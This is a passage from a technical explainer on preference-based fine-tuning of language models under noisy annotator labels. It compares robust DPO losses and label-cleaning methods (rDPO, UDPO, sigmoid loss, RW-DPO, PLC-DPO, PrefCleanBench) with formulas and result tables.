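The first term is DPO's push towards the recorded choice, multiplied by q, the chance that the label is right. The second is DPO's push towards the other response, multiplied by the chance that the label is wrong. If the model favours the rejected response by 3 points and the flip rate is 20%, q is only 0.17, so the net weight on the label is 0.12 instead of DPO's 0.95.

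This limits the damage from a flipped label, but it relies on the model's own predictions. A model that is confidently wrong about a pair will also discount the correct label that could have fixed its mistake. Unlike the rDPO loss, this loss isn't convex in the margin, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution even for a linear reward model.

The pushes are also small, with a weight of at most 0.10 at 40% flips. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version, α-UDPO, that multiplies the loss by a constant to bring the maximum weight back to 1. The two versions usually performed about equally well, possibly because the optimiser, AdamW, already rescales gradients.

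### Is the exact likelihood biased?

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected the exact likelihood as biased in 2024, but Wang and colleagues called it unbiased in 2026. Both descriptions can be right because they refer to different things.

The 2024 objection concerns the value of the loss. Averaged over flips, the exact-likelihood loss on a pair doesn't equal the clean DPO loss at the same margin, and rDPO was built to make those two numbers equal. But training uses only the margin at which the loss is lowest. If p̃ is the recorded share of labels for A, the average exact-likelihood loss is lowest where the predicted share matches it:

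ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ) = p̃.

If the flip model and the Bradley–Terry model are both right, the observed preference rate p̃ equals (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), where ε is the flip rate and m is the true margin. Maximizing the exact likelihood with the correct ε therefore recovers m, and the rDPO loss is also lowest at m. The label-smoothing loss is generally lowest at a different margin, although Ray Chowdhury and colleagues put label smoothing in the same category as the exact likelihood.

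For one pair with many labels, rDPO and the exact likelihood give the same estimate whenever a finite estimate exists. They differ when a model shares what it learns across pairs. Suppose a reward model with one parameter, θ, sets the margin to θ on half the pairs and 4θ on the other half. If the true θ is 1 and 20% of labels are flips, then by standard large-sample formulas rDPO needs about 2.5 times as many labels as the exact likelihood to estimate θ equally well. This is because rDPO, unlike the exact likelihood, doesn't take into account that almost every label against the better response is a flip when the margin is 4.

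In return, rDPO requires fewer assumptions. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits the true preferences, rDPO still learns the same approximation to them that DPO would learn from clean labels. Training with the exact likelihood gives a different approximation, because it may treat part of the misfit as flipped labels.

### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Some losses cancel uniform flips without knowing how common they are. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals a constant K for every margin. Its average over flips is then

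(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) + ε · ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(Δ) + εK.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that L(Δ) + L(−Δ) is the same for every margin Δ, random flips scale the expected loss down and add a constant, which doesn't change where the minimum is. The DPO loss isn't symmetric, because this sum grows with the size of the margin.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea from classification to preference training in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), worked best with language models. It lies between 0 and 1, so no single label can contribute much, and its weight, σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ), shrinks when the model's preference strongly matches or strongly contradicts the label. They also tried the ramp loss, which replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight slope between two flat ends.

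Symmetric losses don't preserve the size of a preference. The average sigmoid loss on a pair is lowest at an infinite margin whenever one response has a majority, whether 51% or 99%. With unlimited training, β would no longer keep the policy near the reference policy. Nishimori and colleagues do prove that if annotators compare every pair of responses and data are unlimited, the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, and the resulting policy earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This guarantee is fairly weak, since a policy can improve on the reference policy and still be far from the best one.

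They also argue that the guarantee covers one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's. It does cover a bias towards the first position if the developer shuffles the order, but not a bias towards particular responses wherever they appear. Suppose people truly prefer GPT-4's response to a prompt 40% of the time, and annotators reverse 30% of the labels against it and none of the labels for it. The recorded labels would then favour it 58% of the time, and a model trained with any loss described here would learn the wrong order.

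### Distributionally robust DPO

Distributionally robust optimisation normally trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of its data, so that it performs acceptably even if the real world differs from the training set. With noisy preferences this would backfire, because the examples a good model fits worst are often the flipped ones. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use the mathematics of this approach but reweight the data in the opposite direction, although they describe the result as a worst case. The loss of their method, Dr. DPO, is

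−β′ · log(average of σ(Δ)^(1/β′)),

where the average runs over pairs and β′ is a new setting. The method multiplies DPO's usual weight on each pair by a factor proportional to σ(Δ)^(1/β′), so labels that the model already finds likely count for more. They illustrate this with two pairs whose labels have log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0 under the model. At β′ = 0.1, the first pair gets practically all the weight. At the default of β′ = 1, the factors are about 1.42 and 0.58. A very large β′ turns the method back into DPO.

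At the default setting, Dr. DPO is nearly the same as the sigmoid loss. Its loss becomes −log(average of σ(Δ)), which is lowest exactly where the sigmoid loss, the average of σ(−Δ), is lowest. If Dr. DPO averages over one batch at a time, the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each batch.

A higher β′ keeps the margins finite but doesn't restore their true values. At β′ = 2, the best margin on a pair with many labels is twice the margin that DPO would learn. With 20% flips, true margins of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.14, 1.97 and 2.64. The small margins are about right, but the large ones are still compressed. Halving β would have a similar effect.

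### Is it safe to overestimate the flip rate?

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so training must rely on an assumed rate. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still reaches the correct solution when the assumed rate is higher than the actual one. For α-URM and α-UDPO, they recommend a default of a = 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%.

The proof assumes that true preferences are certain, so the correct margin is infinite. If the assumed flip rate is too high, the recorded majority is larger than that rate would allow, and minimizing the loss pushes the margin to infinity, which is correct only because of this assumption. The single-pair simulation has the same limitation.

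If true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model instead, the best margin for an assumed rate ε̂ satisfies σ(Δ) = (p̃ − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), and it is infinite if p̃ is 1 − ε̂ or more. This is what happens when the actual flip rate is 10%:

| Assumed flip rate | True margin 0.5 | True margin 1 | True margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
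| 20% | 0.68 | 1.44 | infinite |
| 30% | 1.07 | 3.23 | infinite |
| 44% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves the margins between DPO's and the true ones, so it is no worse than using DPO. Overestimating it keeps the better response ahead in each pair but exaggerates the margin. At the recommended default, any true margin above 0.28 becomes infinite. The same table applies to rDPO, but overestimating is more dangerous there because the gradient never fades as it does with the exact likelihood, where training in practice stops at a finite margin.

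The default setting, a = 0.8, works well in experiments. As a approaches 1, the exact-likelihood loss approaches (1 − a) · σ(−Δ), a scaled-down sigmoid loss, and at a = 0.8 the two differ by at most 12%. A developer who uses the default is therefore training with something close to the sigmoid loss. The good results suggest that it helps to give little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, not that 44% of the labels are flips.

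### Tests on film reviews

The clearest success for rDPO comes from the film-review experiment of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, in which GPT-2-large, a small 2019 language model, completed the openings of reviews. With 10,000 training pairs and 40% of the labels flipped, they obtained these average rewards after 1,000 training steps:

| Method | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
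| DPO | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 0.78 |
| PPO with label smoothing in the reward model | 0.87 |
| PPO with the rDPO correction in the reward model | 0.94 |

The spread of DPO's rewards suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1. If so, an average of 0.88 means the policy wrote a negative review about one time in eight. With rDPO, the average reached 0.99 within 200 steps and stayed there.

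This set-up suits rDPO unusually well. The researchers added the flips themselves, so they knew the flip rate. They also kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and, before flipping any labels, always marked the response with the higher reward as chosen. The true preferences were therefore certain, so continually pushing for larger margins did no harm. The task is also easy, because positive sentiment is a single simple feature that appears in every pair.

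The differences were smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where the researchers added no flips and didn't know the flip rate. They measured how much training raised a model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B improved by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with rDPO. With a Llama model as the judge, GPT-2-large improved by 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%, respectively.

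### Tests on dialogue and summaries

Later comparisons differ on how much rDPO helps. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs and gave rDPO the true rate of added flips. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' responses against reference responses. With 40% flips on Anthropic's data, the win rates were 79.6% for DPO, 79.7% for rDPO and 82.1% for the sigmoid loss. Each is an average over ten random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5 points. The sigmoid loss's lead is too large to be due to chance in sampling the responses, but the seeds changed only that sampling, so the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

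The rDPO result may not be a fair test, because the paper's appendix prints the second term of the rDPO loss with the wrong sign. If the code has the same error, the loss is a scaled-up version of label smoothing. The error may be only a misprint, since the appendix also swaps the two weights in the label-smoothing loss. A model trained on that version would learn to prefer rejected responses, and the label-smoothing models did far too well for that, so the code must differ from the appendix in at least that formula.

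Wang and colleagues found large gains for both rDPO and their own loss. They trained two small models for three epochs on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and on Reddit summaries, then had GPT-5 compare each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. Wu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's data and compared its responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives win rates with 40% added flips. The table's third method is Dr. DPO for Wu and colleagues, the sigmoid loss for Nishimori and colleagues, and UDPO for Wang and colleagues.

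| Source | Model and data | DPO | rDPO | Third method | Third method's lead over DPO | The same lead with no added flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic | 49.0 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 12.7 | 2.3 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Anthropic | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
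| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic | 69.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | 56.1 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B, Anthropic | 58.2 | 68.1 | 73.0 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B, Reddit summaries | 54.5 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 16.8 | 10.7 |

The third method beats DPO in every row, and its lead is always larger when flips are added. At the settings these researchers used, it also works roughly like the same method throughout, because Dr. DPO at its default is close to the sigmoid loss and UDPO moves towards it as *a* rises. Label smoothing rarely helped DPO. Wang and colleagues found that it slightly lowered DPO's average win rate for both small models, as the theory predicts.

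UDPO's advantage also appears in larger models. On UltraFeedback without added flips, it raised the win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 56.3% to 60.6% for Qwen-3-8B, and from 65.7% to 73.0% for Qwen-3-14B. In a small human evaluation of Qwen-3-1.7B trained with 40% flips, three people judged responses to 100 prompts, and the average win rate was 67.6% for UDPO and 62.6% for DPO. With GPT-5 as the judge, the gap was nine points instead of five.

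For reward models, the exact likelihood (URM) did better than the rDPO correction. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses, then compared that response with the model's default output. Averaged over both datasets and all flip rates, the win rate for Llama-3.2-3B was 75.5% with an ordinary reward model, 75.7% with the rDPO correction and 79.4% with URM. When they used the reward models to train Qwen-3-1.7B with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, URM raised the win rate from 48.5% to 56.5% with 40% flips, and from 55.0% to 60.3% with no added flips.

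### Why the gains vary

Longer training probably explains part of the difference. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, DPO lost 4.9 points after one epoch in the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues and 15.6 points after three epochs in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Both used 3-billion-parameter Llama models. A model trained for longer has more time to memorise flipped labels, so a better loss can prevent more damage. The judges, baselines and starting models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

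A simpler experiment by Nishimori and colleagues also suggests memorisation. They trained reward models for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, using the digit itself as the true reward and drawing labels from a Bradley–Terry model. With 10% flips, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% to 80.8% for the ordinary logistic loss and from 91.2% to 88.9% for the sigmoid loss. With unlimited data, uniform flips would not reverse which digit of a pair usually wins, so most of the logistic loss's drop must come from fitting individual labels. At 40% flips, accuracy fell to 68.8% even with the sigmoid loss, and to 58.3% with the logistic loss. The proof that flips leave the sigmoid loss's minimum unchanged applies to the average over unlimited labels, whereas these models were trained on only 10,000.

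Some of the gain has little to do with correcting flips. IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to keep margins from growing without limit, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. It has no setting for the flip rate. Yet in the Llama-3.2-3B experiments by Wang and colleagues, IPO's average win rate was 81.8%, compared with 71.4% for DPO and 85.9% for UDPO, so it achieved about 70% of UDPO's improvement over DPO. For Qwen-3-1.7B, it achieved a little under half.

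Wang and colleagues also tuned DPO less than the corrected losses. They tried three settings of ε or a for each corrected loss at each noise level, but DPO has no such setting, and they kept β fixed at 0.5. The 14-point lead over DPO on Reddit summaries without added flips could come from errors already in the data, from the extra tuning, or from a β that doesn't suit DPO in this set-up. Tuning β for DPO would help separate these explanations, since a lower β can make up for part of the shrinkage.

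Win rates can also rise as label quality falls. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% of labels flipped, while its accuracy at predicting the labels of test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. The added flips can't have taught the model more about human preferences, so the higher win rate must reflect chance or something else that affected the judge's choices. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO's lead over DPO was smaller on accuracy than on win rate, at 3.6 points.

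### Choosing ε without clean labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε for Anthropic's dialogues by trying 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and measuring how often the policy's implicit reward agreed with held-out labels. Agreement was highest at 0.1. The held-out labels contain flips too, but the better model still agrees with more of them on average, because a model that ranks a share A of pairs in the order the annotators meant agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε) · A of the noisy labels.

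Flipped labels in the held-out data make differences in accuracy between values of ε harder to detect. A five-point improvement in true accuracy shows up as three points at a flip rate of 20% and one point at 40%, while the standard error with 1,000 held-out pairs is about 1.5 points. Accuracy also counts only which response scores higher, whereas ε mainly affects the size of the margin. If ε = 0.1 gives the highest accuracy, it is a useful setting, but the result does not show that the flip rate is 10%.

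The exact likelihood of the held-out labels is a better criterion because it penalises margins that are too large or too small. To compare values of ε, the developer has to restore the constant −log(1 − ε) that UDPO leaves out. Without it, raising the assumed flip rate lowers the loss for any model, and the loss falls to zero as a approaches 1.

In principle, researchers can estimate ε from the labels alone if annotators compare several responses to the same prompt. In the earlier three-response example, the recorded shares were 72.8%, 72.8% and 78.9%. A Bradley–Terry reward fits all three only if the flip rate is 20%. But this method assumes that flips cause every departure from the Bradley–Terry model, and differences in taste between groups of annotators can also cause them. It also can't be applied to each prompt separately if the dataset has only one pair per prompt.

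Developers who are still collecting labels can estimate the flip rate more directly by mixing in pairs with an obvious right answer and counting the mistakes. If annotators mislabel 8 out of 100 such pairs, the flip rate is about 8%, give or take five points. This estimate will be too low if annotators make more mistakes on harder pairs, but for these losses it is safer to be somewhat too low than too high.

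## Can individual wrong pairs be found and repaired?

A loss that assumes a single flip rate can cancel the average effect of flips without identifying any of them. A developer who could find the wrong labels could reverse or drop them and train as usual. How many flips a developer can find depends mostly on how much the two responses in a pair differ.

### What one label can reveal

Suppose someone knows the true margin Δ between two responses, sees one label, and considers a flip as likely as not. An unflipped label favours the better response with probability σ(Δ), and a flipped one does so with probability σ(−Δ). The best guess is therefore "flipped" whenever the label favours the worse response. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that even this guess is wrong with probability

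1 / (1 + e^|Δ|).

An unflipped label favors the worse response with probability σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward margin between the two responses. This probability is 27% at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 4. If labels flip at rate ε, then by Bayes' rule the share of labels for the worse response that are flips is εσ(Δ) / [εσ(Δ) + (1 − ε)σ(−Δ)]. Real flip rates are well below one half, which lowers this share and makes it harder to justify calling a particular label a flip.

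| True margin | Chance of misjudging a label, flip as likely as not | Labels for the worse response that are flips, ε = 10% | The same, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 15% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 86% | 93% |

A label that favors the worse response is probably a flip only if the margin between the two responses is above log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, this threshold is 2.20. Below it, most labels that favor the worse response come from ordinary variation in annotators' choices rather than from flips.

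Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than finding most of them. If all n pairs have a margin of at least Δ, the expected number of misjudged labels is at most n · e^(−Δ), which drops below one once Δ passes log n. The same paper proves that exact recovery is possible when every margin is slightly larger than log n. For 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11, a margin at which annotators would pick the worse response about once in 60,000 comparisons. The paper also proves that if a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some limit, the chance of any method identifying exactly the right set of flips falls to zero as the dataset grows.

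Nobody can repair ambiguous pairs one label at a time, because a flipped label on such a pair looks just like an ordinary choice. These flips also do less harm, so the ones worth looking for are on clear-cut pairs. But a practical method first has to estimate which pairs are clear-cut, usually from the same noisy labels.

### Where the evidence comes from

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the source of the running-routine example, trains several reward models on the dataset itself and treats a pair as suspicious if its average reward gap is negative, meaning that the models score the rejected response higher on average. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested a version with eight models that treats a fixed share of pairs as wrong, starting with the lowest average gaps. They also tested a committee of six publicly available reward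 models, which marks a label as wrong if more than half of them score the rejected response higher.

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PerpCorrect, which finds and reverses flipped labels using perplexity, a measure that is low for text to which a language model assigns high probability. The method first trains a model with DPO on about 50 pairs known to be correct. For each pair in the noisy data, it then subtracts the log-perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A flip swaps the two responses and reverses the sign of this difference, so the differences for flipped pairs should mirror those for correct pairs. PerpCorrect repeatedly retrains the model on the pairs with the highest and lowest differences, reversing the labels of the highest. Finally, it fits two mirrored bell curves to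 the differences, reverses the labels of pairs above the point where the curves cross, and estimates the remaining errors from the curves' overlap.

The other methods use the policy's own margin and act during training. R3M (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) treats flips as rare outliers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes R3M as adding a correction to each pair's margin and penalizing each correction in proportion to its size, so that most corrections stay at zero. R3M's theory requires the share of wrong labels to shrink as the dataset grows, and there is no reason to expect this in real annotation.

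ROPO (Liang et al.) combines the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss, giving the sigmoid loss 14 times as much weight by default. If the policy contradicts a label by 3 points, that pair's gradient weight is about 0.39, compared with 0.95 in DPO. Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, it samples new responses to the prompt from the model and adds a pair in which one of the original responses is labeled as preferred to a new one.

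Liang and colleagues show why the DPO loss alone is a poor filter for flipped labels. Suppose 60% of annotators truly prefer A and the flip rate is 30%. The recorded share for A is then 54%, so a fully trained DPO model gives labels for A a probability of 54% and labels for B 46%. An error of four points on each of two such pairs is enough to make a wrong label look better than a right one. The sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 100% instead of 54%, which leaves far more room for error. In a test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth were flips when ranked by ROPO loss, compared with 34% when ranked by DPO loss. But a target of 100% makes an annotator's chance choice look as wrong as a flip, so the detection limit still applies.

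PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, sorts pairs into the clean, flipped and tied states described earlier. It subtracts a running average from each margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get z. The clean score rises with z, the flipped score with −z and the tied score with −|z|. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which the method uses to mix the losses for the three states. If no state clearly dominates, the method stays close to plain DPO.

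Subtracting the average can make PLC-DPO lean towards reversing a label that the policy favours. With an average margin of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, this happens to a label that the policy favours by one point, because its z is −1.

### One RW-DPO update, step by step

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proposes RW-DPO, which gives each pair a weight w, the probability that its label matches the true preference. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. In effect, w replaces 1 − ε in the exact likelihood with a separate value for each pair.

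Without a penalty, this likelihood would give a weight of 0 to every label that the policy contradicts. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty that rises as the weight w falls below 1 and then levels off. The cut c sets how strong a contradiction must be before the weight drops, and the saturation weight sets the point below which lowering w further adds no penalty. The language-model experiments used c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, which fix the two constants in the update at λ = e^0.85 − 1 = 1.34 and a = −log(0.005)/λ = 3.96.

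Training begins with plain DPO, for the first 43 of 621 updates, so that the margins carry some information. After that, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Compute each pair's margin in favour of its label and divide it by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, taken from the 2,000 most recent margins. Call the result z. Margins grow during training, so without this rescaling a fixed cut would catch more and more pairs.
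2. Convert z to an agreement score, m = tanh(z/2), which runs from −1 to 1. If m is zero or positive, set w to 1.
3. If m is negative, compute v = λ + log(w)/a from the current weight, and replace the weight with the smaller of 1 and v(1 + |m|) / [2|m|(1 + v)]. If v is zero or less, set w to 0.
4. Repeat step 3 until the weight stops changing, then update the policy using the new weights and the original margins.

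If the policy contradicts a label by one point and the standard deviation is 0.5, then z is −2 and m is −0.76. The first pass lowers the weight from 1 to 0.66, and the second lowers it to 0.64, where it settles. The push towards the recorded choice is then 0.12, compared with 0.73 under DPO.

The method can reverse a label, but the language-model runs never did because the weight can't fall below 0.54 at these settings. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, labels with z below −1.87 would end up at 0.

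When the simulated data contained flips only on pairs with margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO caught 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO caught 99% but flagged 15% of the correct labels, and an R3M-style method flagged 35%. Simply dropping the worst-fitting pairs did about as well as RW-DPO, catching 94% of the flips and wrongly flagging 0.4% of the correct labels.

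With uniform random flips, finding individual errors brought almost no benefit beyond modeling a single flip rate. The average estimation error was 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.385 for the exact likelihood with a single flip rate, and 0.632 for DPO. The researchers tuned every method on correct labels, which a developer may not have.

The language model's margins were much less reliable for finding flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, RW-DPO flagged 31% of the flipped labels and 11% of the correct ones, so only 40% of its flags were right, compared with 20% for random flagging.

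### When the judge learned from the labels

Most of these methods judge labels with a model that learned from them. Early in training, the model's margins are little help in identifying wrong labels, and later it may have memorised the flips, which then look correct. The circularity also appears in RW-DPO's likelihood, which stays the same if every label is reversed and every weight w becomes 1 − w. Only the initial DPO training and the penalty on low weights favour the solution that treats most labels as correct.

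Correct but unusual labels are especially likely to be mistaken for flips. Suppose most annotators favour long, confident answers, but one expert picks a short answer because the long one cites a paper that doesn't exist. A policy trained on these labels will probably prefer the long answer. The expert's label then contradicts the policy just as a flipped label would, and the repair removes one of the most informative labels in the dataset.

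Cho and colleagues tested whether PLC-DPO just reinforces its own early guesses. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight it placed on a label being flipped was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. Extending the plain-DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well that weight separated the two groups. On pairs without added flips, the weight also predicted where the label would conflict with scores from Skywork, a separate reward model. These results are good evidence that the method detects random flips, but they don't show what happens to the expert's label. Random flips are the easiest errors to catch because the rest of the data contradicts them.

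Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, weight preference pairs without relying on labels known to be correct. They translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and tune the weights so that the model's preference stays the same. This can expose an unstable judgement, but it would miss a consistent error, such as always preferring the response with an invented citation.

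A few trusted labels provide firmer evidence. Kong and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dataset with higher-quality preferred responses. PerpCorrect's reward accuracy on test pairs was 81.4% with 10 trusted pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. In their main comparison at the same flip rate, DPO reached 53.2%, rDPO 90.5% and PerpCorrect 94.9%.

Golden HH is an easy test, however, because its chosen responses are consistently better in similar ways. On conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, PerpCorrect reached only 68.5% with a smaller model, compared with 52.4% for DPO.

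### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses, trained it with DPO, and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average scores for nine of the methods.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
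|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models object: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models object: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six object: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six object: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o objects: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o objects: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
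| Smallest reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest reward gaps: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting models won or tied against models trained on uncleaned data 65% to 77% of the time. Because this figure includes ties, equally good models would score above 50%.

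Five of the approaches were tested with both removal and reversal, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee flagged and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Reversing the label doesn't help when both responses are useless. But on Anthropic's dataset, reversal did better than removal when all six models disagreed with the label. This fits the earlier relabelling study, where most of the labels reversed in the unanimous group had been plain mistakes.

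Some of the differences look like instability in training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected halved the score, but removing every pair that a majority rejected, including those same pairs, raised it by a third. It is also unclear how much data to remove. Yeh and Li put the best share at 20–30%, but on UltraFeedback the reward-gap method scored below the uncleaned baseline at every share from 10% to 40%, and its score fell with each increase.

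Majority-vote removal also raised the score in 26 of 28 further tests that trained Llama-3-8B with other algorithms. One of those algorithms was rDPO, so cleaning the data can help even when the loss already corrects for noise. With four other base models, removal helped in every test on Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight tests on the other two datasets.

Keeping only the most complex prompts improved the score on three datasets, even though this method doesn't use the labels. Better prompts may therefore explain part of the other methods' gains. PrefCleanBench can't separate this effect from that of removing or correcting wrong labels, because nobody knows which of the original labels are wrong.

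### Why can repaired labels beat clean ones?

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did better with flipped labels than plain DPO did with the original ones. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, for Qwen2.5-1.5B after two epochs on UltraFeedback. The two corrected losses with a single flip rate used the true rate of added flips.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
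| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's apparent rise is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at 30% flips. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so their lead can't come only from undoing the researchers' flips.

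One explanation is that the original labels already contain mistakes and chance choices. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, chance choices lowered the win rate about as much as flips did. A method that overrules labels in favour of the response that usually wins can remove some mistakes and some chance choices. Skywork contradicted 22.9% of the original UltraFeedback labels that Cho and colleagues checked, so there are many labels such a method could overrule.

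But PLC-DPO's largest gains came on Golden HH, where it won 73% to 80% of comparisons with DPO, depending on the base model. Few labels in that dataset should be wrong, so repairing labels can hardly explain these gains.

Faster training might explain RW-DPO's advantage over plain DPO. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO was far from fully trained after one epoch, with a win rate of 37.8% that rose to 50% after a second. RW-DPO reached 48.8% in a single epoch. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that margins grow faster when a method stops contradictory labels from pulling them back. The single-rate losses fit this pattern, since rDPO pushes margins harder than DPO and did better, while label smoothing pushes them less and did worse. Giving DPO more epochs or a lower β would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

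The choice of judge may also contribute, because these win rates come from Skywork's judgments and PLC-DPO tends to reverse the labels that Skywork contradicts. At 30% flips, RW-DPO's win rate was 20 points higher than DPO's, but its preference accuracy on held-out original labels was lower (61.2% versus 65.3%).

ROPO also outperformed DPO on Reddit summaries with no added flips. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries was 78.8% with ROPO and 56.8% with DPO, and ROPO still reached 79.2% with 40% flips. ROPO's extra pairs train the model to prefer the dataset's responses to the model's own, which may help whether or not any labels are wrong. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and 40% flips, the changed loss added 3.7 points to DPO's win rate, filtering added another 1.7, and the extra pairs added nothing.

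Cleaning can also make the trained model worse when few labels are wrong. Cho and colleagues trained ROPO on Nectar, a comparatively clean dataset, and it won only 26% of comparisons with DPO. After they flipped 30% of the labels, it won 69% against DPO trained on the same flipped data. PLC-DPO won 50% on the original labels and 72% on the flipped ones, so its corrections did no harm on the cleaner data.

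### Three votes or three pairs?

Asking more people about the same pair provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

At a flip rate of 20%, a majority vote of three judgements cuts the error rate to 10.4%, but those judgements could have labelled three different pairs. Under the earlier rule, flips multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so matching one clean label takes 2.8 judgements with single labels and 3/(1 − 0.208)², or 4.8, with majority labels.

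| Flip rate | Error after three votes | Judgements per clean label, one vote per pair | Three votes per pair | Cost of a new pair above which three votes are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 judgements |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 judgements |
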